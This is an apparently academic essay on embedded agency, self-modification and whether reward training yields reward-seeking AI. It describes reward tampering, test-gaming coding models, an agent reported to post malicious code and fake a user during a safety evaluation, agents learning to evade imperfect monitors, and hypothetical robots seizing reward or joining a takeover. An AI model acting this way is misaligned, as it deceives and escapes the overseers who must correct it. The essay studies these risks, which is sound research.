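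AIXI's hypotheses also leave out its own computation. They are all programs, and no program can compute AIXI's choices, so every one of them is wrong about a world that contains AIXI. Size is part of the problem for any embedded agent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* explains that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself. More memory wouldn't be enough, because an agent that could always compute its next action before choosing it could then do the opposite, which would make the computation wrong.

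An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule is guaranteed to eventually predict well only if it gave the truth some probability at the start. Game theorists call this condition a *grain of truth*. AIXI meets it in any computable world that it acts on from outside, but not in a world that contains AIXI.

### What happens to the earlier theorems

According to Theorem 16, a realistic agent never adopts a successor that is worse by its original goal. The theorem assumes that the agent gets exactly the successor it picks, that the rest of the world doesn't react to the choice, and that the agent can find an optimal policy however much computing this takes. All three assumptions are doubtful for a physical agent. For example, an installation can fail halfway, and people may read the new code and react to it.

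Orseau and Ring show that the results depend heavily on the world not reacting to the agent's code. For any agent, there is an environment that recognises its code and gives it a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other agent a reward of 1. So once an agent's code is part of the world, no agent can match every other agent's long-run reward in all environments. To get reward in this environment, an agent should turn itself into a different agent as soon as possible. The environment is contrived, but a customer who refuses to deal with one manufacturer's robots creates a mild version of it.

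The earlier theorems also let a policy depend on the agent's entire history. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent stores its memories in the world, where other things can alter them. If its memories are wrong, the agent can't follow a policy that depends on its true history.

A real system's best reason for rewriting itself is to think faster or better. An agent with unlimited computing power has no such reason, because it already computes optimal policies. Theorem 16 therefore provides little information about the most likely kind of self-modification, in which an agent builds a successor that can work out things it can't.

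### Putting the whole agent into the world

Orseau and Ring's own remedy is to let the world run the agent. In their 2011 model, a computer outside the world still ran the agent's code. In the 2012 version, the agent is simply a region of the world, and the laws of that world determine what the region contains next:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\Big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

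Here $\pi_1$ is the initial program, which has a maximum length, and $\pi_t$ is whatever occupies the agent's region at step $t$. The function $\rho$ gives the probability of each next state of the region, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on step $t$.

AIXI's value formula selects the best action at every future step, whereas Orseau and Ring's selects only the initial program, and physics determines everything that happens afterward. They accept that, as a result, only whoever writes that program makes a genuine choice.

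One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a block of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and the utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy it. The best initial program is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, which may require the program to learn about gliders and avoid them. The program need not represent the utility function.

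The formula also avoids the problem of self-reference. It scores each candidate program by what would happen if someone started it, whether or not the program can reason about itself. But Orseau and Ring give no method for finding the best program, and they admit that they know very little about $\rho$ for our universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

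The formula describes what designers should build to maximise $u$, whether $u$ counts cans or reads a stored reward. It does not settle what goals a program they actually built would have.

### Predicting one's own actions

A less drastic repair keeps AIXI's way of learning but makes its actions part of what it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It treats the whole history of actions $a$ and inputs $e$ as one sequence that some process $\nu$ has generated, and weights each candidate process by how well it predicted both:

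$$w(\nu \mid h) \;\propto\; w_\nu \prod_k \nu(a_k \mid h_{<k})\;\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}\,a_k)$$

Ordinary AIXI leaves out the first factor in the product, so its actions affect the plausibility it assigns to a hypothesis only through the inputs that follow.

Including that factor can ruin the agent's learning. Wyeth and Hutter consider a simple environment in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and gets the same number back as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the rewards seen so far shrinks towards zero. This can't happen to ordinary AIXI, because one of its hypotheses is that the reward equals the action, and that hypothesis keeps the probability above a fixed level. In joint AIXI, the actions also change the hypotheses' weights, so some sequences keep shifting weight to hypotheses that give the correct next reward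 too little probability.

Part of the trouble comes from the probability that AIXI's hypotheses leave unassigned. *Normalisation* rescales the predictions so they add up to 1. If the predictor gives 0.45 to the right reward and 0.05 to the wrong one, normalising turns these into 0.9 and 0.1. With normalisation, the probability assigned to the actual next input tends to 1 in every deterministic environment that goes on forever, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with chance events, but the question is open.

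The failure also depends on a worst-case sequence of actions that no computable rule could produce. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Joint AIXI has difficulty because its choices are harder to compute than any process it considers. A *reflective oracle* removes this gap. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device.

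A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random. If it gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to solve a problem that had been open in its general form since the early 1990s. The problem arises when two agents try to predict each other. If the first agent's best response isn't among the strategies the second considers, adding it changes the second agent's beliefs and therefore its best response, which the first may not have considered. Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy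 and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs over the set. They also prove that agents will converge to near-equilibrium play in any computable game, even if they don't know the rules, when they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act on it.

Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce better and better guesses at their answers, but with no indication of how close the guesses are. Wyeth and Hutter think that a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle is an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how the model would apply to an agent that improves itself.

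*Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning far ahead. It estimates how much reward each action would lead to if it went on behaving as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In this respect it resembles the realistic agent. Catt and colleagues hoped that many one-step improvements would eventually produce optimal behaviour. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that the original proof of this relied on unjustified assumptions, and repairs it by making the agent occasionally take a random action. With this change, the agent becomes nearly optimal in the long run.

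Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself must also include an optimal policy, and reflective oracles make this possible. Everitt and colleagues warned that an agent that can edit its own code may delete the random actions. The repaired theorem would then no longer apply to it.

Self-AIXI also treats its policy and its environment as independent. It is uncertain about both, but what it learns about one does not change its beliefs about the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its agents consider whole "universes", each of which describes both the environment and the agent, including how the agent learns. If the true universe is among those considered, the agents' predictions become accurate. To make sure that it is, the paper constructs a universal predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents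 that use the same predictor, and proves that one exists.

This repair comes closer than the others to putting AIXI into its own world while keeping a recognisable agent that learns and chooses. A universe could in principle include a technician who replaces the agent's policy. But the main results that Meulemans and colleagues list concern prediction and behaviour among several agents, and none is about an agent that rewrites itself. Their agents are also idealised and start from beliefs that no computer could calculate exactly.

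### When a choice is also evidence

An agent that predicts its own actions can learn something about the world from what it decides. Philosophers disagree about whether this should affect the decision. *Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best expected effects. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that, if chosen, would lead the agent to expect the best outcome, including things the action doesn't cause. AIXI follows a causal rule, while joint AIXI and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues follow evidential ones.

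The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Suppose each copy gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A causal agent defects, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other copy does. An evidential agent that gives probability $q$ to the copies making the same choice values cooperation at $3q$ and defection at $q + 5(1-q)$, so it cooperates if $q$ is above about 0.71. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that favours simple hypotheses will often expect other agents to choose as it does, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

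Causal and evidential decision theory usually agree about whether a lone agent should seize its reward, since the reward is an effect of the seizure. They can disagree when there are many similar agents. Suppose each of a thousand identical robots could seize its reward signal, and the manufacturer will scrap them all if more than a few try. Honest work is worth 80 to each robot, a successful seizure is worth 100, and being scrapped is worth 0. A causal robot reasons that its own attempt hardly affects the total. If it puts the chance of being scrapped at 30% either way, seizing is worth 70 and working is worth 56, so it seizes. An evidential robot might put the chance at 5% if it works and 90% if it seizes, because the others are likely to do the same. Seizing is then worth 10 and working is worth 76, so it works.

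Evidential reasoning can also make tampering more attractive. If a takeover succeeds only when most of the robots join, each robot's decision to join is evidence that the takeover will succeed.

An agent with a stable goal can still have an unstable decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, because its choice can no longer change what is in them. But if it learns about the game before the predictor studies its behavior, it does better by rewriting itself to take only the closed box. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats a decision theory that recommends its own replacement, as causal decision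 theory does here, as in some sense inconsistent.

The evidential theory has similar trouble with bargains that depend on chance. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for \$10, and on tails it pays the agent \$100 if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay gains \$45 on average. After seeing heads, both causal and evidential agents refuse to pay, so before the toss both would want to bind themselves to pay. Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, the agent avoids this conflict by giving the response it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything.

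Everitt and colleagues' theorems exclude these cases by assuming that beliefs about the world don't depend on how the agent modifies itself. In both puzzles, the predictors react to the agent's decision procedure, and an embedded agent can't rule out such reactions.

### Why an agent can't vouch for its equal

An embedded agent also has to decide whether to trust its successors. AIXI assumes that its later selves will choose well. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) observe in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that an agent in Orseau and Ring's framework sees its later selves as part of the environment and has to convince itself that they will behave well.

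In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which in turn approve others, like a tile repeating across a floor. They found that the most straightforward design fails because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic.

Let $T$ be a formal theory, a set of axioms and rules for proving things from them. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$ is true" only for statements $S$ that it can already prove. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself: "If $T$ proves $L$, then $S$."

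1. If $T$ proves $L$, it can also prove that it has done so, because checking a proof is mechanical. Putting the two together, it proves $S$.
2. $T$ can follow this reasoning itself. So it proves "if $T$ proves $L$, then $T$ proves $S$".
3. Suppose $T$ also proves "if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$". It can then conclude "if $T$ proves $L$, then $S$".
4. That conclusion is $L$. So $T$ has proved $L$, and by the first step it proves $S$.

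A theory that vouched for all its own conclusions would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

Fallenstein and Soares show how this affects an agent that has a safe default action and an untrusted component that suggests better ones. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof in $T$ that the suggested action is at least as good as the default. Anyone who believes that $T$ proves only truths can see that this agent never does worse than its default.

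Now suppose the can-collecting robot works this way and wants to build a second robot of the same design. It can prove that the new robot will act only on suggestions proved safe in $T$. To conclude that the new robot's actions will actually be safe, it needs to know that everything provable in $T$ is true. It can't prove this in general because it reasons in $T$ itself. It therefore rejects a successor that we can see is harmless, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*.

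If a successor were simple enough to predict, the robot could check its every action. But a successor is usually worth building because it will think of things its builder hasn't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore ask that the builder's trust rest on general facts about how the successor reasons, so that the builder need not foresee what it will do. *Embedded Agency* describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor is more intelligent than its builder and must still be trustworthy.

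Adding self-trust as an axiom makes matters worse. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants someone to press a button eventually, no matter when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its next self will either press it or have a sound argument that someone will press it later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it concludes that it can wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent that can't trust its successors' proofs can't justify waiting, so it presses the button at once. Any way around the obstacle has to avoid this *procrastination paradox*.

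Schmidhuber's Gödel machine faces the obstacle too. It can't prove its own theory consistent, so it can't approve a rewrite into a machine that relies on that theory. It also has to prove that the rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, which itself means relying on the theory. If the theory were inconsistent, a future version could "prove" anything and might by luck approve the best possible policy. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is better than carrying on. Schmidhuber's guarantee that every rewrite the machine makes is optimal still holds, but the machine may never rewrite itself.

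The trouble also affects agents that don't demand proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agency in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent when the agent can reason about sentences like $L$. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

### Ways around the obstacle

One workaround is for each agent to use a weaker theory than its builder did. Let $T_0$ be ordinary set theory, and let each higher theory add the assumption that everything the theory below it proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can trust a successor that uses $T_6$, but after seven rewrites the agent uses $T_0$, and the sequence has no weaker theory for the next successor.

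Fallenstein found a more promising sequence of theories, in which an agent using one theory can trust proofs in the *next*, so the rewriting can go on indefinitely. The agent can trust only proofs that something checkable holds at every moment, such as "up to time $t$, the AI has not destroyed the world". The claim that someone will eventually press the button doesn't have this form, so the sequence doesn't justify trusting a successor's proof of it. Fallenstein and Soares explain that an agent can restate comparisons of discounted reward in the required form if the quantities involved are computable.

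Another approach is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, so that the first agent still authorises each action. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean keeping some parts of its code off limits. The machine keeps control over its actions but gives up the kind of delegation that makes a successor useful.

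Probabilities may also help. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others showed that an agent can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and be right about them to within any margin, however small, but never exactly. This *probabilistic reflection* gives the agent a kind of self-knowledge that proof alone can't provide. But Fallenstein and Soares note that the procrastination paradox affects this system in almost the same form, and no computer could feasibly run it.

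Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction* in 2016 for agents that haven't had time to work out everything that follows from what they know. It treats an agent's beliefs as betting odds and requires that no reasonably simple and quick betting strategy can exploit them without limit. The agent's beliefs about itself become reliable with time, but its early beliefs can be almost anything. This is a problem for an updateless agent, which judges every choice by its initial beliefs. Demski and colleagues report that an attempt to combine logical induction with updatelessness did not lead to a theorem about self-trust.

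They do prove a simpler result. An updateless agent that chooses its entire policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the world responds only to how the agent behaves and not to how it thinks. They find this unsatisfying because such an agent makes a single decision and never has to trust a later one. A second theorem covers an agent that makes its choices separately and knows nothing about its later self except that it follows the same rule.

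The second theorem needs strong assumptions. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one situation and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice at least as highly as if it knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call the results sketches and expect more realistic versions to keep some limits on self-modification, because an agent that changes itself permanently never sees all the consequences.

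A physical agent could also give up on proof and test its successors instead. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any such test, someone can write a program that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if it passes and well if it fails. Randomized tests that are allowed a limited error rate have the same problem.

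An agent can still avoid accepting bad changes if it also turns down some real improvements, or even rejects every change. If it limits how long it runs each candidate and how many it considers, it can reliably find an improvement in the score measured within those limits, provided one exists. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while true performance falls. A reward maximiser that tested each successor for a thousand steps could pass its goal down such a series and end up with a successor that collects very little reward.

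### How far stability has been shown

The Löbian obstacle leaves an agent's goal stable, because an agent that can't justify any rewrite doesn't change its code. It also keeps all its limitations. The danger comes if the agent, or the people running it, find this too restrictive and accept successors on weaker grounds. The more relevant result is then that of Tětek and colleagues, who showed that an agent's small errors of choice can grow when it modifies itself.

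None of these works proves that a physical agent with limited computing power would keep its goal through an open-ended series of more capable successors. Fallenstein and Soares come closest for agents that rely on proof, but they cover only minor changes and make assumptions about the environment. The versions of AIXI that can model agents like themselves have no limits on their computing power. Omohundro's argument still gives an embedded agent a reason to want successors that share its goal, but the agent may not be able to recognise them.

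This gap affects some parts of the claim about reward more than others. To seize its reward signal, a robot needs to understand its sensors and the people who might stop it, but it doesn't need a theory of its own code. The prediction that it would keep defending the signal for centuries, through many generations of redesign, depends on a kind of stability that nobody has yet established for a physical agent.

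## Do systems trained with reward come to pursue it?

The agents in the formal models rank outcomes by reward because researchers defined them that way. Developers don't write a goal into real systems. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They let it attempt tasks, then use the rewards it receives to adjust the weights. This procedure doesn't guarantee the second of the claim's five premises, that the finished network will rank outcomes by the reward it expects.

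### What a reward does during training

REINFORCE, one of the oldest training methods of this kind, shows how little a network has to know about its rewards. When the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and earns a reward $r$, the training program changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, $b$ is a baseline such as the recent average reward, and the last term is the direction that makes the action more likely. An action that earns more than the baseline becomes more likely in similar situations, and one that earns less becomes less likely. The reward only scales the change, so the network need not receive it as an input, predict it or represent it.

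Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues from this picture that training with reward generally doesn't produce agents that want reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward. He also suggests replacing "reward", which sounds like something pleasant, with "cognition-updater".

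Suppose people press a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Each press updates the robot, strengthening whatever makes it notice trash, pick it up and drop it in. Later the robot works out that the button causes these updates and that it could press the button itself. Turner asks why it would. A press would make further presses more likely, but the robot has never chosen an action for the sake of an update, so training has never strengthened that kind of choice. Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he later noted that this is not true in general and revised the essay to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

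Reward can strengthen only what a system does. Suppose that at each step the can-collecting robot either works, for an average reward of 0.6, or tampers, for a reward of 1, and that REINFORCE adjusts a single weight, the log-odds of tampering. If the robot tampers with probability $p$, the weight changes by an average of $0.4\,\alpha\,p(1-p)$ per step, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a robot that starts by tampering once in a hundred steps will tamper half the time after about 2,700 steps. A robot that starts by tampering once in a million steps takes about 25 million steps to reach the same rate, and if a robot never tampers, training doesn't make it more likely to.

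Textbook theorems guarantee that some learning methods end up with the policy that earns the most reward, on the assumption that the agent tries everything often enough. Turner points out that by this logic your own learning would make you cross the world for a drug that was rewarding enough. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box relies on the same assumption. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but he doesn't think any real system trained with reward becomes AIXI in the limit.

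He also argues, much as Omohundro does, that a robot that already wants trash put away would decline to press the button because pressing it would change what the robot wants. This argument works only if the robot acquires a fairly stable goal before it learns about the button and takes possible changes to that goal into account when planning. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which train a network to act without building a separate model of the world for planning.

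### How training could produce a reward-seeker

Turner accepts that reward-seeking is possible. Suppose you eat pizza because you expect it to be rewarding, and it is. Learning will then strengthen your habit of acting on expected reward, and you will become a little more like someone who wants reward for its own sake. He thinks some people care about reward in this way, though usually as a weaker motive alongside others.

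Training on varied tasks might encourage a system to pursue reward. If an agent solves mazes in one session and writes sonnets in the next, its maze skills are reinforced only in mazes, while the strategy of working out what scores well and doing that is reinforced in every session. Turner mentions this possibility, but adds that such training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities themselves.

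In 2022 Turner expected an agent to form motives connected with the task before it knew anything about reward. Language models don't fit this expectation, because developers first train them to predict large amounts of text, some of which explains reinforcement learning or describes AI systems that crave reward. A thought such as "this answer will score well" is therefore available from the start of training with reward. Turner noted in his 2022 essay that he hadn't analysed this kind of pretraining. He has since withdrawn the argument that reward-seeking would come too late, and considers it more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser in his sense.

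Training that selects for high reward doesn't necessarily produce networks that pursue reward, though a common objection is that it should. Turner replies that this training selects equally for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for going to red objects. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people don't spend their lives trying to leave as many as possible. We can't infer from this comparison how often machines trained with reward will come to pursue it.

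Cohen questions the comparison with evolution in his interview with Hear This Idea. Evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens, so it has not had time to adapt people to a world with sperm banks. A training program with a good model of the world can generate situations in which an old proxy stops working, and correct the network before it encounters one. He also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person unless it was trying to get reward.

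In his other reply, Cohen returns to his agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. The agent must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should do, and it might be able to interfere with that observation. Turner would say that a chess program just wants to win, while Cohen says that it believes reward comes from winning. He thinks these describe the same program, but that his wording makes it clearer how strong a built-in bias the program needs to ignore the other explanations of its reward.

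Cohen's argument is persuasive for agents that keep receiving a reward signal and use it to decide what to aim for, but less so for a network that received rewards only during training. Suppose a game character has always found a star at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the star then moves to the left. Cohen says a rational agent would try one hypothesis, see whether the reward came, and adjust. A network that no longer sees any reward can't do this, and may keep going right.

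Even REINFORCE, which does no planning, can produce a network that tracks reward. Suppose one lever pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, with a 1% chance before each pull that they swap roles. A network with no memory can learn only a fixed preference between the levers, but one that remembers its recent payouts can do better. After a long run of payouts on the left, the best rule is to change levers after three misses in a row. Training can teach the network this rule, which it will then follow even with its weights frozen. But we can't tell from its training whether it would also accept a faked payout, because following payouts was always the way to find the better lever.

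### Agents that plan

Some systems explicitly search for high reward. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers, a second network scores each one by predicting how highly people would rate it, and a program returns the answer with the highest score. The whole system maximises the second network's output among the $n$ answers, even if the language model itself doesn't represent scores.

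An agent that plans further ahead usually can't check its plans against the actual reward, which arrives only after it acts. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* explains that such an agent judges complex plans with a learned value function, which estimates how good they are. Training moves these estimates towards the actual rewards, but they can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations, and a plan to edit its own reward function would be very unfamiliar to the agent.

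The essay's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The drug would produce high reward in the brain, but the person's value function rates taking it as bad, and the value function determines what the person does. Some people go further and change the reward to match their values, as when someone with an alcohol problem takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. This should not reassure a designer, because an agent that edits its reward function to protect what it already values is as hard to correct as one that edits it to get more reward.

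So planning makes the second premise more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. If the agent sometimes tampered during training and scored well, its value function will probably assign tampering a high value. Everitt and colleagues warned about this for an agent that steps on the wrong tiles by accident. If the agent never tampered, the value assigned to tampering depends on how the network generalizes to new cases, which nobody can yet predict reliably.

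### What there is to want

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "objective". It can mean the standard by which training strengthens some networks and weakens others, or whatever the resulting network aims at. Training may select a network for high reward while the network aims at something other than reward, such as cans.

Even if a network does aim at something in the reward process, it is unclear what "reward" refers to, because a physical reward process has several parts. The can-collecting robot could aim at a high output from the reward program, or at a large number in the memory register that stores this output. It could also aim to be the version that the next update strengthens. During training, one action can serve all three goals. But if engineers disconnected the register from the training program, a robot aiming for a large number there would keep trying to set it, while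 a robot aiming to be strengthened would no longer have a reason to.

A robot can tamper with its reward signal without having reward as its goal in any general sense. Whether training produces such a robot depends on how well the training method explores, how easy tampering is, and which policies the network learns most readily.

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the 2022 essay, adds that an AI that cares only about trash would probably still want control of the button, to stop people from changing its goals. It would guard the button without needing to press it. From the outside, this would look much like the takeover that the claim predicts, but the second premise would be false. Even if Turner's argument is right, it therefore removes only one reason to expect a capable system to seize its reward process.

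### Why reward hacking doesn't settle the question

Trained systems often score well in ways that their designers didn't intend. In a boat-racing game, a trained boat collected points by spinning in circles and never finished the course. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent of this kind as "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals above other measures of success". The REINFORCE formula can explain the circling without the desire for reward that this description suggests, because circling earned points and so became more likely. Coding models now do something similar when they write programs that recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers.

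Turner has since argued that such cases do not contradict his claim, which concerned systems that try to raise their reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest value the computer can store. The systems in these cases found unintended solutions that scored well. Even a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else.

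His main evidence is a 2024 Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained a language model on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of trials. The low rate fits his prediction, although the model is now old. The few cases are also informative, because they show that milder kinds of cheating had spread to tampering, even though nobody had rewarded the model for that particular edit.

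People worried about reward hacking don't need to take a side in this dispute. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. It also reports the concern that training rewards systems for high scores, not for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation and then set up a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it.

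A few days later, Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

The agent in Christiano's example lied to complete the challenge it was given. This is alarming evidence that the system will do almost anything to succeed at a task, but it doesn't show that the system cared about a reward beyond the task.

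*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses how incentives in training can lead to behaviour like this. The agent earns a reward for accomplishing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the reward is 10, the penalty is 20, and the agent succeeds 40% of the time if it follows the rules and 90% of the time if it doesn't. Following the rules then has an expected reward of 4. Breaking them has an expected reward of $9 - 20q$, where $q$ is the chance of being caught, so training favours violations whenever $q$ is below 25%.

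Baum warns that further training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers $q$ and makes the system less safe. The agent may learn to respect the rules only where it recognises that it is in safety training. All this can happen without the network reasoning about reward, as long as its behaviour shifts towards whatever received more reward.

### Experiments in which the agent can reach the signal

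Most simulators deliver rewards through a channel that the agent can't touch. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind built a platform called REALab that removed this protection. Feedback in its simulated 3D worlds passes through blocks whose positions encode a number, so an agent can change its feedback by pushing the blocks. Standard agents could learn to do this in the same way as any other rewarded behaviour. The platform made tampering measurable, but an agent that pushes blocks because doing so was rewarded before may be acting only out of habit.

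Africa and Ting, whose result on summaries came up earlier, used REINFORCE to train two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles. In some runs an outside measure set the reward, and in others the model's own grade did. In a third kind of run, the model graded its answer but the grade had no effect on the reward.

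Comparing the two kinds of run in which models graded themselves isolates the effect of control over the reward. On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so more than half of the gap was present without any incentive to inflate. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grades set the reward. Models that controlled their reward didn't always neglect the task. For example, Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

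The study shows that control over the reward signal changes what training produces, but it is weak evidence about the models' goals. The grade was part of the model's output and every high grade earned a high reward, so training made high grades more likely. A model could learn to give high grades without representing their effect.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a different hope, that tampering won't be worthwhile if the agent can gain only a limited amount from it. The agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides a reward for finishing, it gets an internal reward for satisfying three needs, which are to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need $h_k$ lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The internal reward at each step is the fall in total need:

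$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}), \qquad D(h) = \sum_k h_k^2$$

Over an episode, these rewards sum to $D(h_0) - D(h_T)$, because the intermediate terms cancel. Since $D$ starts at 0.75 and can't fall below 0, no policy can collect more than 0.75. In some runs, Metoyer turned an otherwise useless action into a tampering action that set all three needs to zero.

Agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the tampering action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second environment, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20.

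Metoyer's other measurements count against the idea that the agents preferred easy satisfaction to work. When tampering is available, the best routes that solve the task include one or two acts of tampering and earn at least 1.46 on every layout he checked. The trained agents earned only about 0.7, so an agent that maximised reward would have solved the task.

The agents' choices stayed close to random, so they had not settled into pressing the button either. In two of the four main settings, they pressed it less often than a random policy would. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes. Metoyer cautiously concludes that they failed to learn the task. All 20 runs succeeded when he added a penalty of 0.1 for each press, but only 3 of 20 did when the penalty was 0.01.

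The study is good evidence that an accessible reward signal can ruin training, even when the reward is bounded and the best policy would still do the task. It only weakly supports the claim that agents trained with reward come to pursue it. A more capable learner facing the same rewards should do better at the task, since most of the remaining reward comes from doing it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

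None of these experiments shows whether a system wants reward or just repeats what has earned it. A better approach is to change what the system believes about its reward, without rewarding it for anything new, and see whether its behaviour changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with large language models. The researchers are from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

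The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they generate thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and textbook pages, that make fictional claims about what the grader rewards, and train the model to predict the text. The documents never show an AI acting on these claims, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour.

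Their early attempts failed for an instructive reason. When the documents covered the preferences of only one party, models assumed that others shared them. A model that wanted to please users might adopt the grader's favourite coding style because it took users to like that style too. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style $f$ and users prefer the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy uses $f$, the measure is

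$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users prefer } f)$$

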